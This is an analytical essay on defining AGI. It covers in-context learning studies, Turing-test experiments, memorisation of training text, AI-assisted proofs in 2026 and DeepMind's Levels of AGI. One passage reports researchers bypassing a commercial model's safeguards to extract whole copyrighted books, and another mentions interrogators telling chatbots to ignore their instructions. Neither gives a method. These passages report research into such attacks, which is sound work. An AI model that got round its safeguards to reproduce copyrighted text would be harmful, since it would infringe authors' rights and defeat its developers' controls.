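The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also made this objection. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) accuses the essay of lowering the bar, and adds that Shane Legg, who had helped to name AGI, agreed. The essay had claimed that models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, put into words and measure. Marcus and Davis answered that models could not reliably summarise, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Their examples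 are now out of date, and by 2026 language models were proving long-standing conjectures, but their demand for reliability has held up better.

They also argued that finding new uses for a thing does not make it intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games and later used them to train neural networks, and nobody calls the chips AGI. The comparison is imperfect, because a chip needs new software for each use and a language model needs only a description of the task. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a similar comparison when they liken the models to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. People could program ENIAC for very different calculations, but that did not make it intelligent. The essay shows that language models are general in a similar way, but leaves open how well a system must perform before its generality counts as intelligence.

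### How far does in-context learning reach?

The claim about "anything that can be described" is hard to check on a large language model, because nobody knows every task in its training text. Researchers therefore train small networks on number problems, where they control every task. Typically each task is a hidden rule that turns inputs into outputs. The prompt gives examples of inputs with their outputs, and the network has to predict the output for a new input.

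Suppose the training data contains only two rules, y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt gives the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which follow y = 5x. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss treats every prompt as an example of one of the two training rules. Of these, y = 3x is closer to the points, so the predictor outputs 12 for an input of 4, whereas fitting a line through the points gives 20. A predictor that performed perfectly in training would therefore be unable to learn a new rule from a prompt.

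Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training rules. Each rule combined eight inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

A task is one choice of the eight weights *w*. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With many more, it came close to ridge regression, a standard line-fitting method that works for any choice of weights. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks made the network memorise more, and above it, more examples made the network more general. The network became general only by not reaching the lowest possible training loss, so in this setting an imperfect imitator performs well on more tasks than a perfect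 one does.

The new tasks in that experiment were of the same kind as the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead withheld a whole region of tasks from training. They treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks did equally well in every direction, including those they had never trained on. However, that range already covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. Networks trained only within 45 degrees, which covers under 1% of directions, also showed some ability outside that range.

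Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) found less encouraging results in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained a network on straight lines and sine waves. It handled either kind well, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together. They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how much the training data covers than on any general ability to extrapolate.

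Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) show in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* that more diverse training tasks can improve or worsen results, depending on how well they match the test tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that training data with more rare cases makes it easier for a model to pick the right task from the prompt, but harms generalisation when data is scarce. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), which used 16 training tasks, the error on unseen tasks fell at first during training, then rose as memorisation took over.

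So in-context learning can extend beyond the tasks in training, but how far depends on what those tasks cover. The web covers far more than any of these experiments, which is probably why language models seem so adaptable. That breadth also makes it hard to predict which unfamiliar task they will fail at.

Some researchers have tested large models on newly written material that the models can't have seen. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts invented things such as a legal system for a fictional country or a new programming language, and set tasks that depend on them. Without the accompanying documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With the documents in the prompt, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to discover a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated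 world behaves. They often ignored what the documents said.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) identifies part of the problem: models with public weights formed an internal representation of a new pattern in the prompt but struggled to use it in a simple task. The best commercial reasoning models were also unreliable. Both studies date from February 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. Today's models are easily "general" in the 2023 essay's sense, since people can ask them for anything. These results cast doubt on whether they are general in the stronger sense of mastering whatever someone explains to them.

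### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Agüera y Arcas also argues that next-word prediction differs from chess because language is what he described to Musser as an "AGI-complete" task. He meant that a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. The phrase echoes "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for problems whose efficient solution would make a whole class of other problems efficiently solvable too.

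People seem to be a counterexample. Musser points out that some people with brain damage can no longer understand or produce words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

The medical evidence shows that people can reason without language, which is slightly different from the "AGI-complete" claim that whoever masters language can also reason. A counterexample to that claim would have full command of language but be unable to reason, and GPT-3 looks like a candidate. People judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written news articles of about 200 words were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet the model got most four-digit sums wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that fluent writing makes a system seem more intelligent than it is.

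A defender of the claim can answer that GPT-3 was fluent but had not mastered language, since people also use language to write proofs and legal judgments. This answer makes the claim less informative, because mastery that includes predicting every proof correctly requires mathematics by definition. It is more useful to ask how much reasoning a network learns in reaching a given level of prediction, which only tests of actual models can settle. The argument also applies less to skills that people seldom put into words, such as judging how hard to grip a block.

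### The model and the voices it writes in

A prompt determines both the task and who seems to be writing. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and added replies. When they gave it three sample articles followed by a new title and subtitle, it wrote a news report. GPT-3 produced the text in both cases, but it is neither the reporter nor the people replying to the tweet.

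The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the model, which it treats as a simulator, from the characters the model simulates in text. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing a role. On this view, the model has broad abilities, but any one character's abilities may be quite narrow. If the text so far is a ten-year-old's homework on tax law, a good predictor continues it with a ten-year-old's grasp of the subject. A poor answer from one character is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do, just as a bad move from a chess network imitating a beginner is weak evidence of how well it could play. The same caution applies to a model's answers about itself, since, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note, a model may affirm or deny that it is conscious depending on its tuning and prompt.

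Post-training gives a model a default voice, usually that of a helpful assistant, which draws on much of what the model can do. But developers can make the voice narrower. An airline could adapt a leading model to discuss only the airline's flights. Customers would then be using a narrow system, even though the underlying network might keep nearly all of its abilities.

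## Does a language model only repeat its training text?

A network that can write as a reporter or a ten-year-old can also write as a stranger in a chat. If people then mistake it for a human, it may be intelligent, or it may just be very good at copying how people talk. Philosophers argued about this decades before any program could pass for a human in a chat.

### Turing's game and Block's machine

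In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing meant this as a broad test, since the interrogator may raise almost any subject that people can discuss in words. Rapaport points out that Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

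The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that would pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match all three lines so far. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

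This machine answers everything sensibly, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant moves don't show that he can play chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, and that some processes, such as looking up prepared lines, rule intelligence out. Block accepts that a system that works differently from people, such as a Martian with a very different mind, could still be intelligent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disagrees with Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes.

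Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would need to store too many conversations. If an interrogator asked only 20 questions, each chosen from a list of 1,000, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Language models are tiny by comparison, so they cannot work by looking up whole conversations. They could still store many shorter passages and piece them together, so Block's argument remains a reason to examine how a model produces its answers as well as how human they seem.

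### GPT-4.5 takes the Turing test

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran Turing's game with language models. They reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer version of the game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid volunteers recruited online, played 1,023 games.

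The researchers wrote two kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to write as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out key words and replies with stock phrases. For example, if a user mentions their father, ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind about him.

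This table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the program as the human:

| Program | Prompt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | None | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21 | – |

An interrogator guessing at random would choose the program as the human half the time. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt more often than that, so it seemed human more often than the real people did. The undergraduates, who could ask each other about life on campus, were harder to fool than the online volunteers, but they still chose GPT-4.5 in 69% of games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time of the longer games, so the researchers used GPT-5.

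This test is stricter than an earlier one by the same researchers because it compares the model directly with a person. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators spoke to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual people only 67% of the time.

The interrogators' questions affect how to interpret the result. They made small talk in 61% of games, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their reasons for choosing were most often about the witness's writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the program to ignore its instructions, though few tried this. Some correctly identified the human because that witness didn't know something any AI would know.

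In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Turing's game allows questions on almost anything, so it could test a broad range of abilities. The study's interrogators mostly used it to test one ability, passing for a person in a short chat, and the models needed detailed instructions to do that well.

Jones and Bergen argue that the instructions don't undermine the result, because every program needs some and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. They also argue that superficial tricks could not be enough, since a program has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. The second argument is weaker, because an interrogator who judges by style may well prefer a program's slang to a real person's dull but honest answers.

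The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rapaport cites, distinguished friendly conversation from aggressive probing, and most of these games were closer to friendly conversation. When GPT-2 appeared in 2019, Sarah Constantin wrote in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* that its samples looked completely normal to someone skimming them. A careful reader would notice that a news story about unicorns gave them one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws.

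Constantin saw the same problem in judging people. Job applicants all seemed bright in interviews, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. Those who could had seemed no brighter in conversation than the rest. If casual talk reveals so little about a person's reasoning, it can't reveal much about a program's either.

### How much of the text is copied?

A language model can copy a passage from its training text word for word. It can also imitate a style in sentences nobody has written before, as GPT-4.5 did with its slang, or apply a known method to a new problem, as a student does with long division. All three reuse the training text in some way, but word-for-word copying is by far the easiest to measure.

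Researchers usually count the word sequences in a model's output that never occur in its training text. Suppose the training text is "the dog chased the cat up the tree" and the model writes "the cat chased the dog up the tree". Two of its seven two-word sequences are new, and so are five of its six three-word sequences. Because the share of new sequences rises quickly with their length, it is hard to interpret without comparing it to the share in human writing. A high share isn't evidence of thought, since shuffling the words at random would also produce one.

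In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots ordinary requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Up to 15% of the chatbots' text consisted of stretches of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web, a far larger share than in text people wrote for the same tasks. Some of these stretches were stock phrases, but a few answers could be found online in full.

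Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) also compared models with people in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. For sequences longer than four words, the models' text was less novel than human text, and larger models were less novel than smaller ones. For shorter sequences, the models' text was more novel than human text. Judging by both studies, models reuse long phrases more than people do, though most of the models' text is not made up of long verbatim copies.

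A network's size also limits how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training networks on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Networks trained on real text memorised it until they reached this limit. After that, more data made them memorise less of each passage and rely more on general patterns.

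We can apply this figure to Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

405 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.1 bits per token

With Llama's vocabulary, each uncompressed token takes about 17 bits to store. The model could therefore hold well under 1% of its training text without compression, or several times as much with good compression. This estimate is rough because the largest network in the study had only 1.5 billion weights.

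A model doesn't store every text equally. A famous book may appear on the web many times, in full or in quotations, so a model has many chances to learn it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

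*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports similar copying in four commercial models, despite their safeguards. The researchers asked each model to continue a book from its opening, and if it did, they kept asking for more. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced four whole books almost word for word, including *1984*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after a small part of a book.

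These models therefore contain copies of some books, not only patterns. But the researchers had to search for those copies, and most of the training text cannot be stored this way. How a model handles a task it could not have memorised is a separate question.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

One way to test this is to change one rule of a task that is common on the web. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, where people carry at nine instead of ten, the answer is 100. Seven and two make nine, so the last digit is 0 and one is carried. Two, six and the carried one also make nine, so the next digit is 0 and one is carried again. The procedure is otherwise the same as in ordinary arithmetic, but base-9 examples are much rarer.

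In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks of this kind. The tasks included arithmetic in other bases, questions about a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero, and questions about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked simple questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules.

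GPT-4 was almost perfect at ordinary two-digit addition but much worse in base 9. The models tested generally beat chance on altered tasks like this one but did substantially worse than on the familiar versions. A program that only looked up answers would have failed the altered tasks, while one that had learned a general procedure for addition would have done equally well in every base. GPT-4 seems to have learned methods that work best under the conditions common in its training text. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 without practice, though most could work out the answers given enough time.

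A later test checked whether models use a known method where it no longer works. For example, the standard way to find the largest product of two numbers that add up to 10 is to make them equal, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. That method fails if the numbers must be different whole numbers, and the answer becomes 4 × 6 = 24. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) changed 279 difficult competition problems in this way. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.5 percentage points, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9. Both models had been trained to reason at length before answering. Some of their errors came from applying the original method without checking that it still worked.

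The newer models still lost accuracy when the rules changed, though they could solve far harder problems than GPT-4 could. The best models of February 2026 also struggled with the invented rules of CL-bench. Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the old scores are a poor guide to the current gap.

### The "stochastic parrot" argument

The best-known name for the view that language models only repeat their training text is "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, as when a program draws the next token at random.

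Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller gave the reasoning behind this in an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. Training text contains only the words, so they argue that a system trained on nothing else cannot learn the relation.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages two people send each other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller argue that any meaning in the octopus's earlier messages came from the person reading them.

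Karvonen's chess network is evidence against the claim that a language model only stitches together pieces of its training text, because it learned to keep track of the board from the text of games alone. A defender of the parrot argument can reply that chess is a special case, because the list of moves completely determines the position, while no amount of writing about coconuts completely determines what a coconut is.

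Bender and Koller's premise that the system learns only from the form of language doesn't describe the leading models of 2026. During post-training, these models also write code, run it and receive a reward if the program works, whereas the octopus never gets to try out its advice. It is debatable whether a working program counts as contact with the world in Bender and Koller's sense.

The argument also combines the claim that models do not understand what they write with the claim that they only rearrange what others have written. The first could be true without the second. A system could understand nothing and still produce a correct proof that nobody had thought of, and such a proof would count against only the second claim.

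### Mathematics that nobody had written down

In 2026 language models settled two famous problems whose answers could not have been in their training text. The first was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A row of *n* points spaced 1 apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a step of five spaces along a row has length 1, and so does a step of three spaces across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid then has 12 others at distance 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, such a point has 36, which gives about 18*n* pairs. The number per point keeps growing in finer grids, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement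 could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* was large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For some fixed positive δ, the proof constructs larger and larger sets of points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and two points are one unit apart if their difference has size 1. The new proof replaces these with points from a series of richer number systems, called number fields. Each system has a degree, roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify one of its members. As the degree rises,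 both the number of points and the number of unit distances per point can grow exponentially:

points ≤ *b*ᶠ and pairs per point ≥ *a*ᶠ, so pairs per point ≥ (points)ᵟ, where δ = ln *a* / ln *b*

Here *f* is half the degree, and *a* and *b* are constants greater than 1. If *a* were 2 and *b* were 1,000, δ would be about 0.1. In the simplified proof δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed number above zero is enough to refute Erdős.

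Most of the ideas in the model's argument already existed. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build suitable series of number fields, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The step that produces many numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree of the fields grow without limit is new to this problem. They also found part of the model's argument needlessly complicated.

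This is reuse of methods at a high level, and mathematicians differ over how much originality it took. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, thinks the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". But OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who checked the result, said in the same article that AI can persist with difficult approaches for longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

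The model was not repeating the experts' opinion, since most of them probably believed Erdős was right. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof. The agents worked for 15 rounds, with software that carried partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. Their result suggests that anyone who knew the right literature and kept trying could have found the idea, though no person had in 80 years.

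The second problem, the Jacobian conjecture, dates from the nineteenth century. It concerns maps that move points using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If this number is never zero, the map can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that if the number is also the same everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

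In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and they verified the map with a proof checker. The map takes three numbers to three others:

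F(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

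*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains why the counterexample was so much harder to find than to check. The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample. Mathematicians have since worked out a geometric explanation for why the map sends three points to the same place. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways. Tao still has no fully satisfying explanation for one of the coincidences that make the example work. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

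Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* contrasts this result with the unit distance proof, which combined ideas from distant fields. The difficulty here seems to have been searching a vast space of possible maps. When the article appeared, the prompts and the model's output were not public, so outsiders could not tell how the search worked or how much the mathematicians had guided it.

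Even after the discovery, a user could get the old answer from Claude. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, replied that no counterexample existed. That was accurate when people wrote its training text. Models from one company could thus help overturn a conjecture and also repeat the outdated view of it, depending on the request.

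These two results refute the claim that language models can only repeat their training text, since nobody had written either answer down. They do not show what imitation alone can do, because both models had been through post-training. To find that out, researchers would have to give the base models the same problems, with as many attempts and as much time.

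## DeepMind's Levels of AGI: breadth and level as two scales

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed classifying systems only by what they can do, regardless of where their abilities come from. Like Turing, they separate what a machine can do from whether it thinks, and they consider capability easier to measure. Their scheme would give Block's machine the same rating as a person who gave the same answers.

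Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one has to cover both breadth and level, which they call generality and performance. They also wanted a series of stages instead of a single endpoint, like the car industry's levels of driving automation. Under their scheme, a general system must be able to learn new tasks and ask a person for help when needed, but it doesn't need physical skills.

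### Where the table puts AlphaGo, AlphaFold and ChatGPT

The scheme has five levels of performance, plus a Level 0 for things that are not AI. Scope has only two values. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These are some of the placements that Morris and colleagues made in 2023:

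| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; leading language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
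| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. They place AlphaGo one level lower, at Level 4, even though it beat Lee Sedol. They describe their placements as approximate. They first called Level 4 "Virtuoso" and later renamed it "Exceptional".

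ChatGPT is general, but at the lowest level, Emerging. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a few strengths don't raise it. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of 2023 were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

Later papers have misreported these placements. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) says AlphaGo was rated superhuman. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says Morris and colleagues considered current systems Competent narrow AI and not AGI of any level. The original table lists language models as Competent narrow AI only for a subset of tasks, and lists them as "Emerging AGI" overall.

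The label "Emerging AGI" could mean either a kind of AGI or something on the way to it. Morris and colleagues use it for what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant when they declared that AGI had already arrived. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is probably the best match for many existing definitions, including Legg's. OpenAI's charter is more demanding, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues match that definition to Level 4. People who disagreed about whether AGI existed in 2023 could therefore have agreed on what ChatGPT could do and disagreed only about which level to call AGI.

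Competent AGI is harder to reach than it may sound, because from Level 2 upwards the scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. Most people have never learned to program, read an X-ray or translate Finnish, and nobody matches the median practitioner in every specialist skill. If the list of tasks includes many of these skills, a system could be broader than any one person and still fall short of Competent AGI.

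The scheme rates what a system could do, which may differ from the results users get. Morris and colleagues gave the image generator DALL-E 2 an Expert rating because it made better pictures than most people can draw, even though it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users struggled to write good prompts.

Breadth can partly make up for a lower level. Morris and colleagues expected people to use a narrow system as a consultant, for instance to speed up programming, once it reached the Expert level. They expected the same of a general system at only the Emerging level, because it would probably exceed its overall rating on some tasks.

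*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), a report on what might follow AGI, defines AGI as Competent AGI. It described the models of the time as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". This is a judgement, not a test result, and developers have released stronger models since. Models have shown a very high level in mathematics by proving famous conjectures, but to rate as Competent AGI they would also have to reach the median level on most other cognitive tasks.

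### Breadth depends on the pass mark

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so a system's breadth depends on the pass mark:

breadth at pass mark *t* = number of tasks on which the system scores at least *t*

Suppose System A scores 60 on each of ten tasks, while System B scores 95 on three of them and 30 on the other seven. The number of tasks each system passes depends on the pass mark:

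| Pass mark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 3 |
| 80 | 0 | 3 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 |

A is broader at a pass mark of 50, and B is broader at 80. Which system is more general depends on what the systems are for. A company that needs passable work on everything would choose A, and one that needs excellent work on B's three tasks would choose B. One system is broader than another regardless of the pass mark only if it passes at least as many tasks at every mark and more at some.

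A pass mark can also make steady progress look sudden. If a new version of a system scores 55 instead of 45 on each of ten tasks, its breadth jumps from zero to ten at a pass mark of 50, but doesn't change at a pass mark of 40 or 60.

If A's and B's scores were percentiles of skilled adults and the ten tasks fairly represented human cognitive work, the DeepMind scheme would rate A as Competent AGI, because it is above the 50th percentile on every task. B would be only Emerging AGI, because it is at the Expert level on three tasks but below Competent on the other seven. ChatGPT had a profile similar to B's in 2023, with a few stronger abilities and many weaker ones.

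These ratings also depend on how many tasks count as "most". If three out of ten were enough, B would be Expert AGI and outrank A. Morris and colleagues hesitated to set a percentage. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. At a pass mark of 80, B passes three tasks out of ten, or 30%. If testers divided each of those three tasks into seven smaller ones and kept the other seven unchanged, B would pass 21 out of 28, or 75%, without improving at anything. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include, and they don't propose a benchmark. They recommend a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks, and suggest that practical, open-ended tasks would be more informative than tests that are easy to score automatically.

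### Does generality come in degrees?

The table gives level five steps but treats scope as a choice between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, arguing that generality comes in degrees. They propose five grades, plus a zero for systems that can't perform any task:

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
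|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human cognition | – |
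| G.5 | Perform all human cognitive tasks in every domain | – |

The objection holds for the table but less so for the definition behind it, since a "range of tasks" can clearly be larger or smaller. The grades capture differences that the two columns leave out. A self-driving car has to handle junctions, pedestrians and route planning, so it is broader than a Go program, yet Morris and colleagues would call both narrow. Gato would probably be narrow too, because its 604 tasks, though varied, were a fixed set.

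However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify how well a system must perform to earn each grade, though "master" and "work successfully" imply some level of skill. Depending on the standard, ChatGPT-3.5 might belong in G.4 or fall below G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more capable but has the same grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record its advantages under other headings, such as autonomy and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

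DeepMind designed the grades for governance, where breadth can matter even when the level is uncertain. A specialised system may cause serious harm in its own field, but a general one can spread problems across many sectors and be used in settings nobody planned for. A regulator might therefore want to know how widely a system could be used before knowing how well it performs in each setting.

Another solution is to add a category to the original table. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places "specialized generalists" between narrow and general systems and cites Google's medical model Med-Gemini as an early example. System B might belong there, since it attempts everything but excels at only a few tasks.

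All these schemes count tasks or domains, but "general" has other meanings too. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of generality in machine learning in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. One is the capacity to be trained for any task, which is close to what the AlphaZero paper meant by a general algorithm. Others include performance on tasks a model wasn't trained on and the variety of data it can handle, which was one of Gato's strengths. They also cite another paper's observation that most research doesn't define the term, even where the argument depends on it. Morris and colleagues did define it, so readers can see what their definition leaves open.

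### A profile of ten abilities

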